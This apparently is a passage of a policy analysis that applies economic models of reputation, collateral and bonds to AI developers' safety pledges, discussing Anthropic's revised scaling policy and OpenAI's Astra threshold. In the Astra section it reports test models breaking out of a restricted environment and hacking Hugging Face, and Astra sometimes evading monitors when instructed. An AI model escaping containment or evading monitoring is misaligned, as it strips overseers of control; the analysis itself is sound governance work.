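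The error does affect the range of asset prices for which collateral lowers the threshold. The published range for r is about 0.75 to 2.95 when β = 0.5. Correcting the sign lowers the upper limit to 1 + ½√(β(4 − β)), or about 1.66. For example, a borrower with a prior of 0.45 and an asset worth twice her income, well within the published range, would get 2.58 by pledging the asset and 2.75 by selling it. The most she can safely promise is 2. Half the time the price ends up above that, and a strategic borrower then repays too, so repayment doesn't show whether a borrower is strategic. If she pledges the asset, she also has to wait until date 1 for any value above 2, whereas a buyer would pay for it at once.

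Lukyanov attributes the lower limit to lenders recovering little from a cheap asset, which makes loans expensive. But the limit comes entirely from A, and borrowing can be worthwhile even when the best promise is smaller than 2y. If the asset is worth half her income, a borrower with a prior of 0.45 can promise 1 and get 1.40 in total, compared with 1.25 from selling. Likewise, when r = 1 the break-even prior is about 0.30, somewhat below the theorem's 0.375. The theorem therefore gives a sufficient reputation but not the minimum.

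None of this makes a strategic borrower reliable. In the running example, she defaults about 77% of the time at date 1, and she defaults on any later loan. She also gains more from the arrangement than the honest borrower (2.20 versus 1.86) because she gets the same first loan and can walk away from it. Lenders break even only because they expect these defaults and charge for them. The collateral widens the range of reputations at which an honest borrower is willing to make a promise, which she then keeps.

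### Whether reputation really fails alone

In the combined model, an honest borrower with a prior of 0.4 and a nearly worthless asset can still get about 0.90 by borrowing, compared with 0.75 from not borrowing. She has almost nothing to pledge, so her reputation must be supporting the loan. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reputation alone supports no loans below a prior of 0.5.

Lemma 3.2 of the paper shows how an honest borrower could borrow without any asset. At date 0 she receives 0.4 for a promise to repay 1. A strategic borrower would default at date 1, so repaying proves that she is honest. Lenders then lend her 1 without interest, which she repays from her income at date 2. She gains 0.4 at date 0 and a net 1 to spend at date 1, together worth 0.90.

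This is an equilibrium, meaning that each side's behaviour is the best response to what it expects of the other. Not borrowing is also an equilibrium, because if lenders believe that anyone who asks for an unsecured loan is strategic, nobody asks. To choose between them, Lukyanov uses a rule from Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993) and describes it as selecting the equilibrium that is best for the honest type. By that description, the rule should select the outcome worth 0.90, but the proof concludes that it selects no borrowing. The proof caps the second loan, made after the types have separated, at an amount that is zero whenever π0 is below β. In the combined model, a borrower who has proved her honesty can borrow her full income y at that point.

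The comparison reverses if borrowers and lenders reach the better outcome. Reputation alone then supports loans at any prior of at least β², which is 0.25 in the example. The borrower with a prior of 0.4 would sell her asset for 1 and borrow on her reputation, for a total of 1.90. She gets only 1.86 by pledging the asset, so the collateral would add nothing.

Lukyanov's model is consistent with a weaker claim. Lenders who have no reason to treat repayment as evidence of honesty may refuse unsecured loans, and a borrower cannot change their expectations by herself. Pledging an asset might help move both sides to an outcome in which repayment counts as evidence. The model does not establish this, because its method of choosing among equilibria differs between the two cases. It does show how collateral and reputation can interact, and why a kept promise is most informative when the collateral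 is inadequate, but it does not prove that an honest borrower with a middling reputation needs collateral.

### Other assumptions

Lukyanov also finds that pledging an asset can be worthwhile even if its price never changes. With the price fixed at 1 and a promised repayment of 2, the borrower owes more than the collateral is worth from the start. A strategic borrower is therefore tempted to default at date 1 without any fall in price, so repaying distinguishes the honest borrower from the strategic one. The honest borrower gets 1.90 in total, the same as she would get from selling the asset and reaching the better unsecured outcome. In this case the asset contributes only its sale price, and the rest of her gain comes from proving her honesty.

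The uniform distribution of prices matters more, because the neat division into prices at which the borrower defaults, sometimes defaults or repays depends on it. The result that a known strategic borrower will in effect sell her asset holds as long as the price stays the same on average. If she expected it to rise, she might keep the asset unless she was very impatient. Lukyanov says that adding more dates is straightforward, but with many dates and other distributions, the prices at which she keeps or sells the asset may no longer form a single range.

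The model also assumes the borrower cares only about the discounted total of what she spends, which economists call linear utility. Someone with ordinary preferences would also borrow to even out her spending over time, so her decisions would depend much more on when her income arrived. Lukyanov expects the main result to be much less clean in that case.

The assumption about honesty is harder to defend. The model's honest type never defaults, however much repayment costs her, whereas real people may keep a promise at moderate cost but break it when the cost is extreme. Lukyanov suggests an alternative in which each borrower has a cost of default known only to her. She would default if the gain exceeded that cost, so lenders would learn from each repayment that her cost was at least as large as the gain she gave up. Lukyanov leaves open whether the results would hold there.

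Survey evidence fits a private cost better than a division into two types. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) asked Americans when they would walk away from a mortgage they could afford. According to the summary in Bandyopadhyay (2026), *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default*, almost nobody would do so if the debt exceeded the home's value by less than 10%, and moral views strongly affected the answers.

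### Borrowers who cannot pay

In the model, the borrower knows her future income and never promises more than she can repay, so every default is a choice. Real lenders often cannot tell whether a borrower is unwilling or unable to pay.

Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, separated the two using mortgage and bank account records for 3.2 million borrowers at JPMorgan Chase. Some homeowners defaulted even though their homes were worth more than their debts. They had no strategic reason to default, and their incomes had fallen sharply in the preceding months. The incomes of "underwater" defaulters, who owed more than their homes were worth, had fallen by almost as much.

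From this comparison they estimated that only 6% of underwater defaults came from the fall in the home's value alone. Another 70% came from a financial setback that would have caused default regardless of the home's value, and 24% required both. Earlier studies had put the purely strategic share at 30–70%. Ganong and Noel attribute the gap mainly to poor measurement of income shocks, which made many forced defaults look like choices. Choice may still have played a part in the 24%, since some of those households might have found the money if their homes had been worth keeping. Even so, a large fall in the asset's price, which makes Lukyanov's strategic type default, was rarely enough on its own. The study found little sign of strategic default until the debt was more than twice the home's value.

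If some honest borrowers are forced to default, a default is weaker evidence that a borrower is strategic. Suppose that in the running example the price falls to 0.6, every strategic borrower defaults, and 20% of honest borrowers lose their incomes and have to default too. Repayment still proves honesty, but a borrower who defaults now has a 12% chance of being honest, compared with zero in the model. Lukyanov recognises that in such a setting a default would not completely destroy a reputation. A strategic borrower would also have a little less reason to repay, since she could be mistaken for an honest one who had run out of money.

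Firms may behave more like the model's strategic type than households do. Bandyopadhyay studied 91,767 US commercial mortgages, whose borrowers are businesses. Default depended more on a property's income than on the size of the loan relative to the property's value, which again suggests that ability to pay matters. But among some heavily indebted properties, default became more common as income rose. A lack of cash can't easily explain this, and Bandyopadhyay interprets it as owners choosing to walk away from buildings that were no longer worth the debt.

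Bandyopadhyay argues that firms have weaker reputational reasons to repay than households. An asset manager or a subsidiary set up to own one building decides whether to repay on behalf of many investors, and no individual is disgraced by a default as a homeowner would be. The study did not measure this difference directly, but if the argument is right, a prior based on how individuals treat their debts would overstate a company's willingness to repay.

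## Judging a pledge backed by reputation alone

Reputation can hold a strategic developer to its pledge only if outsiders can see a breach, enough of them respond by withdrawing something the developer values, and the developer expects that it would miss what they withdrew. Economists have studied these conditions most closely in lending to governments. A lender usually cannot seize a country's assets, so it needs another reason to expect repayment.

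### Whether a defaulter still needs trust

The traditional explanation for why a country repays its debts is that it wants to be able to borrow again. *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) showed that this motive is not enough if the country can still save abroad at the normal rate of return after a default.

Suppose a country's debt would never exceed 100 and the interest rate is 5%. The country waits until it owes 100, defaults, and opens a foreign savings account. From then on it pays into the account whatever it would have paid its lenders, and withdraws whatever it would have borrowed, plus an extra 5 a year. The balance always equals 100 minus the debt the country would otherwise have had, so it never falls below zero. The country gets through bad years as well as before, never needs a lender again, and is better off by 5 a year, so lenders who foresee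 this will not lend.

The argument still holds if the country's income is uncertain, because the country can use the account to pay for insurance in advance. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders must rely on direct penalties, such as disrupting a defaulter's trade.

The argument against relying on reputation alone assumes that a developer that breaks its pledge can buy with cash what it used to get on trust. An AI developer can do this in some of its dealings. A software firm that pays for a coding model by use can see whether the code works, and needs little faith in how the developer handles weapons risks. A developer that has become unpopular with recruits can offer higher pay. But it can't so easily buy a hospital's confidence in a safety claim the hospital can't test, or a legislature's willingness to leave the industry alone. Reputation therefore gives a pledge more support when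 more of the developer's business depends on trust that money can't easily replace.

Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, replied that a country has relationships with others besides its lenders. A country needs its lenders' trust only temporarily, because saving can eventually replace borrowing. But a default may also show others what kind of government they are dealing with. If one of those other relationships stays valuable for as long as trust lasts, fear of damaging it can support a large debt.

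If a developer breaks a safety pledge, people may also doubt its other promises, such as those about customers' data or the figures it gives investors. However, a bank might decide that the company is careless with the public but reliable with paying clients, and keep buying from it.

A valuable reputation takes time to build. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) describes a market in which some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and a third group can choose. Lenders see only whether each borrower repays. Suppose that of 100 borrowers, 30 are safe, 50 are risky and 20 can choose, and that risky projects fail half the time. If those 20 choose risky projects, 35 of the 100 borrowers default in the first year, so lenders charge everyone a high rate. At that rate, even a borrower with a safe project keeps little after repaying. A clean record then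 isn't worth protecting, so the 20 do choose risky projects.

After three years, about 39 borrowers have never defaulted, and 30 of them are safe. Lenders now expect about 11% of the 39 to default, so they charge much less. A borrower who can choose between safe and risky projects would lose these low rates by defaulting, so she may switch to safe ones. Diamond finds that reputation does least for borrowers with short records. This fits the general pattern in Lukyanov's model, where a borrower needs a fairly good reputation before it gets her a loan.

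AI developers have short track records on demanding safety pledges. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, but for over two years their most demanding promises required almost nothing of them, because no model had come close enough to the thresholds that would trigger them. In 2026 both companies had to decide what to do about promises that were becoming hard to keep.

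### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the original terms of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards for that level were ready. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

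Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, and publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its industry recommendations include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

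Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. Appendix A of the policy covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
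| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. For now, it means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

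The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation, where an adverse shock is most likely and the temptation is strongest. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which leaves the level of risk unclear. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and the company thought some safeguards it might need later would be impossible without their help. It cited a report by RAND,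 a research institute, which described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The main argument in the policy itself is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the pledge in anticipation of a temptation that no rival's release had yet created.

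Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more favourable after studying it. They thought the old promise had raised the reputational stakes, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A risk report that admits to an unacceptable danger and then justifies the release would not provoke the same reaction. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new reports, although Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

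They also describe a loss of trust. The old policy made an exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards, but put it in a footnote. Many people believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was harsher, judging that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

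Three further versions followed within about three months, according to the history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1, from 2 April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Outsiders cannot enforce this, because it does not oblige the company to pause. Version 3.2, from 29 April, is more useful to them because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside review of the risk reports. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic lists no change in any of the three versions that restores the promise to pause.

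Reputation did not keep Anthropic to its original terms, but it may have affected how the company changed them. Anthropic could have invoked the footnote when the time came, or set its future safeguards low enough to meet easily. It says it rejected the second option because that would have undermined the policy's spirit. Instead, it announced the change and explained it at length, which it would have had less reason to do if it did not care about its reputation.

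### Breaking a pledge and rewriting it

A developer breaks a pledge when it acts against the terms in force at the time. Anthropic changed the terms first, so it no longer commits a breach by releasing a model that it would have had to hold back under the old policy. The consequences for the developer can be very different from those of a breach, even if the result for the public is the same.

Let K be the value of the reputation that a developer loses by openly rewriting its pledge. If it rewrites early enough, it still gets the whole gain G. A strategic developer will choose the cheaper way out, so reputation alone holds it to the original terms only if

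qL ≥ G and K ≥ G.

The second condition has no q because everyone can see a published revision. In the calm quarter of the earlier example, the expected loss from a breach was $2.4 billion. If rewriting the pledge would cost only $0.5 billion in reputation, the developer will keep the original terms only while the temptation is $0.5 billion or less. Making a breach easier to detect or more shameful does not change that limit.

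K is probably much smaller than L. A developer that rewrites its pledge early hasn't yet endangered anyone, and it can usually offer a respectable reason. Both honest and opportunistic companies revise their policies, so observers can infer little from a revision about whether the company is honest.

Two earlier changes by Anthropic show why it is hard to judge a pledge backed by reputation alone. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy required. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it first put its next level of safeguards into effect, it narrowed the security standard for that level to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on theft by insiders.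 Both explanations are plausible, but a company that wanted easier terms could have given the same ones.

Someone judging a pledge should read its earlier versions as well as the current one, and note whether the developer loosened the terms just before they would have applied. They should also check who can approve changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No one outside the company's own governance can block a change.

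### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause builds the revision into the pledge from the start. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause expanded. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, in October 2024, required only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into asking the US government to regulate the risk.

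On their reading, version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic previously began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker commitments and adds stronger ones if its rivals do so too, or if it has a clear lead. The strongest safeguards depend on competitors in both versions, but uncertainty about a rival now leaves those safeguards out instead of keeping them in place.

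OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. Even then, it must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement requirement is valuable because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI uses the clause.

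There is a serious case for such clauses. If a rival has already released a model that gives useful help to terrorists, a second company may prevent little harm by holding back a similar one. A company that pauses alone also loses customers and influence to competitors that may be less careful. And a conditional promise that a company will keep may be better than an unconditional one that nobody expects it to keep.

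Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor is less careful could lower standards across the industry if every developer has one. Suppose three developers may each relax to just above the level of a careless fourth. The fourth then sets the standard for the whole industry, although none of the other three has broken a pledge. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets the condition. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found this kind of clause in "all the developers", and the institute's index describes it as an incentive for a collective race to the bottom.

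A pledge with a competitor clause, like one that demands less in a boom, is easier to keep because it protects the public less when competition is fiercest.

### OpenAI and the Astra threshold

OpenAI had made a firmer promise on paper. Its framework commits it to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when told only the goal. OpenAI had not yet written the safeguard standard it would have to meet to end the halt, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

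A model called Astra got there first. The main events were:

- **July 2026.** OpenAI models under test broke out of their restricted environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra played no part. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.
- **7 August.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
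- **18 August.** OpenAI gave details of the two-week pause, and said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, was still on hold.
- **28 August.** It restarted the large run.
- **1 September.** It concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- **3 September.** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

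Read strictly, the framework required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had specified the missing safeguards. OpenAI stopped only part of the work, but it has two possible defences. The first is that before 1 September it had decided only that Astra might be Critical. The second is that the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which it could say it began doing on 7 August. These defences are reasonable enough that an arbiter might well find no breach. But OpenAI wrote the new requirements during the weeks when it needed to meet them, and then decided for itself that it had.

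OpenAI's published test results show outsiders that Astra's safeguards improved, but not that they met a standard, because OpenAI had not said beforehand what score would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

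The delay may still be evidence that reputation works. OpenAI volunteered the finding, and nobody outside could have known that Astra was close to the threshold. It also acted even though its main rival, Anthropic, had said a few days earlier that Anthropic's own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, justified the slowdown by referring to what the company had "always said" it would do, as a company would if it believed people would hold it to its word.

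The delay also seems to have been fairly cheap. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement and kept working on its existing products and much of its other research during the delay. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes the company as saying it "incurred great cost". Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the hack at between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of its size but leaves out lost sales and delayed research. The new monitoring is a lasting expense, using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Nobody has published an estimate of what the delay itself cost, so G remains unknown.

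OpenAI was also under several other pressures to be cautious. The two-week pause followed the hack and probably began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. A company whose models have just escaped from a test has strong practical reasons to repair its defences, whatever it has promised. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face. But Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson explaining that Astra was released late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time to make the launch safe.

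The White House was also developing a process for reviewing models before release, and OpenAI told it about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

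Some of these pressures are forms of reputation. A company that fears a harsher law because legislators have stopped trusting it is protecting L. But repairing a broken test environment would make sense even for a developer with no reputation. The hold on the largest training run is better evidence for the pledge than the two-week pause, because it continued after the most urgent repairs. The case is consistent with the pledge having influenced the company under moderate temptation. It doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had needed six months, or if a rival had released an equally capable model in the second week.

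On 18 August, OpenAI also said it was revising the Preparedness Framework, which contains its pledge, now that its models were approaching thresholds written when the dangers were hypothetical (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. The revision could strengthen or weaken the pledge. The clearest sign will be whether OpenAI keeps a duty to halt and states in advance what would end a halt.

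Outsiders know about both cases mainly from the companies' own announcements, which also limits their value as evidence. If a developer had quietly decided that a similar model fell just short of its threshold, there would have been no pause or rewriting, and probably no news story. Known cases may therefore make pledges look more reliable than they are.

### What compliance studies measure

Studies of many companies at once avoid some of this problem, although they too depend heavily on what companies disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments that began in 2023, checking what each company had made public against detailed criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights,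 where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A company with a zero may still have kept its promise, since it may have excellent security and sensibly keep the details secret. But outsiders can't tell that company from one that has done nothing, so they can't use reputation to reward the first or punish the second. The first of the three conditions therefore fails for one of the most important promises.

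In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety promises in twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which the company would pause.

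The Future of Life Institute's index covers both promises and conduct. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including answers from the five companies that completed its survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

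| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI's grade is borderline, and the index also lists it as C+ in one place. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. If they are right, companies usually rewrite such promises, and Anthropic's case was unusual mainly for the attention it received. The evidence predates OpenAI's slowdown in August, so the company's grade includes no credit for it.

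The grades depend on expert judgement and on documents the institute cannot verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, because readers can check that finding by comparing successive versions of the frameworks.

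None of the three studies separates out the promises that were expensive to keep. A company can earn a high score by publishing documents, reporting on its tests and rewarding people who find flaws, all of which cost little compared with delaying a major model. The scores therefore show reasonably well how transparent and well organised a developer is, but they are a poor guide to what it will do after an adverse shock.

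### The search for a penalty or a reward

No published measurement shows that Anthropic lost customers, staff, investment or value because it dropped its promise to pause, or that OpenAI gained any of them by slowing down. Either effect may have occurred, but it would have been hard to isolate.

Share prices are the usual evidence because they react within hours to news about a company's future. In August 2026 both companies were still preparing to list their shares, so neither had a daily price to examine. Private funding rounds happen too rarely to show the effect of a single announcement.

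Customer numbers are available more often, but other events would also have affected them. In the week of its revision, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Anyone who began or stopped using its products that week could have been reacting to either decision. At OpenAI, the hack, the slowdown and the release of its most capable model all came within about two months. Anthropic's refusal may also have protected its reputation. Cole and Kehoe argue that people judge character across relationships, and by that reasoning a company that has just given up a government contract over a principle is harder to dismiss as an opportunist.

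The evidence about staff is anecdotal. Axios names four senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems and the head of ethics, but gives no reasons for their departures. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause. If so, employees are an important audience for these pledges, partly because they can see evidence that customers can't. Testing this would require comparing departures with normal turnover and with departures at rival companies, and no such comparison is available.

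The index comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in the previous edition, in winter 2025, and was still C+ after it had dropped the promise, while its framework received the highest grade of the nine. The overall grade averages six areas, so it could easily hide a fall in one of them, and it doesn't measure revenue. Still, the reviewers sharply criticised Anthropic for removing the promise and urged it to restore it, yet ranked it first because they were comparing it with companies they thought were worse.

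The same may be true of customers and recruits who care about safety. If every leading developer has loosened its pledge, they achieve little by leaving one for another, so their threat to leave is weak. L and K therefore depend on how rivals behave as well as on how much people disapprove. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a pledge has to guess both values, and the events of 2026 give no reason to assume that K is large.

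## Judging a pledge backed by a bond alone

A developer that forfeits a bond loses the same sum whether or not its customers, recruits and legislators care about the breach. It also can't avoid the loss by rewriting its safety framework, provided that someone else holds the money and the bond refers to the original terms. With no reputation at stake, the earlier test becomes qB ≥ G, so in principle a large enough bond could deter even a developer that nobody trusts from breaking its pledge.

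### The case for bonds

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to keep police officers, auditors and other enforcers from taking bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out a simple version of their argument. An enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. One who takes a bribe b keeps both the bribe and the wage if nobody notices, but with probability p someone does, and the enforcer falls back to v. Taking the bribe doesn't pay if

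w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

If the bribe is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, the job must pay $40,000 more than the alternative. To avoid overpaying, Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job. A recruit pays a $40,000 entry fee, which serves as a bond, and earns it back through the higher wage. An honest enforcer ends up with ordinary market pay but stands to lose $40,000 if caught taking a bribe.

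Mann's rule, the gain divided by the chance of discovery, would give $50,000 here. The figures differ because an enforcer who is caught in this model doesn't keep the bribe. A developer that releases an AI model early usually keeps the revenue even if the breach is discovered later, so Mann's rule suits a safety pledge better.

The argument seems to make inspections almost unnecessary. Audits cost the employer money and a larger fee does not, so the cheapest policy is to audit very rarely and charge a very large fee. At a 1% chance of detection, the fee would be $990,000. Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986), in *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?*, similarly conclude that ordinary employers should, in theory, spend nothing on monitoring and demand very large bonds.

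A bond can also benefit the party that posts it. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared posting a bond to giving a hostage, and Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, gives the full model. Suppose a buyer orders a part from a supplier, who must first spend $8 on tools that have no other use. The buyer learns what the part is worth to it only after the supplier has spent this money, and the value could be anything from nothing to $100. Making the part costs another $40.

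If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to recover the cost of the tools from the orders that go ahead, and Williamson's formulas give a price of $60. The buyer then cancels 60% of the time, including when the part is worth $50 to it and would cost only $40 to make. If the buyer instead posts $8, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the price falls to $48. The buyer then cancels only when the part is worth less than $40, and its average gain rises from $8 to $10. A developer might likewise post a bond willingly if customers or governments offered it better terms in return.

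Employers rarely ask workers to post bonds. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) reported that about 7% of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and that a group of large retailers spent 0.42% of their sales on security. Firms would not need to spend so much on monitoring if they could demand larger bonds. Workers' lack of cash can't fully explain why bonds are rare, because most workers have some savings and firms rarely ask even for those.

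### When the developer cannot afford a large enough bond

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties that cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may therefore spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

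Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer $20 million and halve the chance of a $10 billion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents $50 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to buy it. But if the developer has only $3 billion, the safeguard reduces its expected liability by $15 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The developer would need assets of at least $4 billion before liability gave it enough reason to buy the safeguard.

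Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which excuses a party that took proper care. Under that rule, the developer with $3 billion would buy the safeguard, because spending $20 million would free it from an expected liability of $30 million.

A bond's terms can make the developer forfeit it for leaving out the safeguard, even if no accident follows. The bond then has to offset only the $20 million the developer saves by leaving the safeguard out. With an 80% chance of discovery, a $25 million bond would be enough, whereas ordinary liability requires the developer to have $4 billion in assets. This is the strongest argument for tying a bond to conduct instead of harm.

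The difficulty returns when the temptation itself is large. In the earlier example, an adverse shock raised G to $5 billion, and a developer with no reputation needed a bond of $6.25 billion. Few companies could set aside that much, and those that could might still object to the cost of tying it up. Mann illustrates this cost with a manufacturer that must lock its drill press in a bank vault to get a loan. If the developer could earn four percentage points more by investing the $6.25 billion in its business, the bond would cost it $250 million a year even if it kept every promise.

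Large requirements also exclude companies that would have behaved well. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would keep out some firms that were willing to pay the $100,000 and might have taken reasonable care. In AI, a high fixed bond would favour the richest developers, whatever their safety records.

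Insurance can supply money that the developer lacks, but it may not give the developer a reason to be careful. The person with $30,000 may not buy full cover for a liability of $100,000, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that they would never have borne. A government can make cover compulsory, but this can make the client less careful if the insurer can't observe the client's precautions. In Shavell's example, a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance might skip inspections, because its own $200 million is no longer at risk.

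### Breaches that nobody can prove

The required bond grows quickly as breaches become harder to establish. With G at $5 billion, the bond must be $6.25 billion when q is 80%, $25 billion when q is 20%, and $100 billion when q is 5%. Most developers therefore could not post a bond large enough for Becker and Stigler's cheap combination of rare checks and huge penalties, and a bond depends on good inspection almost as much as reputation does.

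Even constant inspection may not produce proof. Olken describes a field experiment in Indonesian villages building roads with public money. In some villages, the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to 100%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the villages had used, and compared its cost with the accounts. About 28% of the reported spending was missing in the villages without the extra audits, and 19% in those with them.

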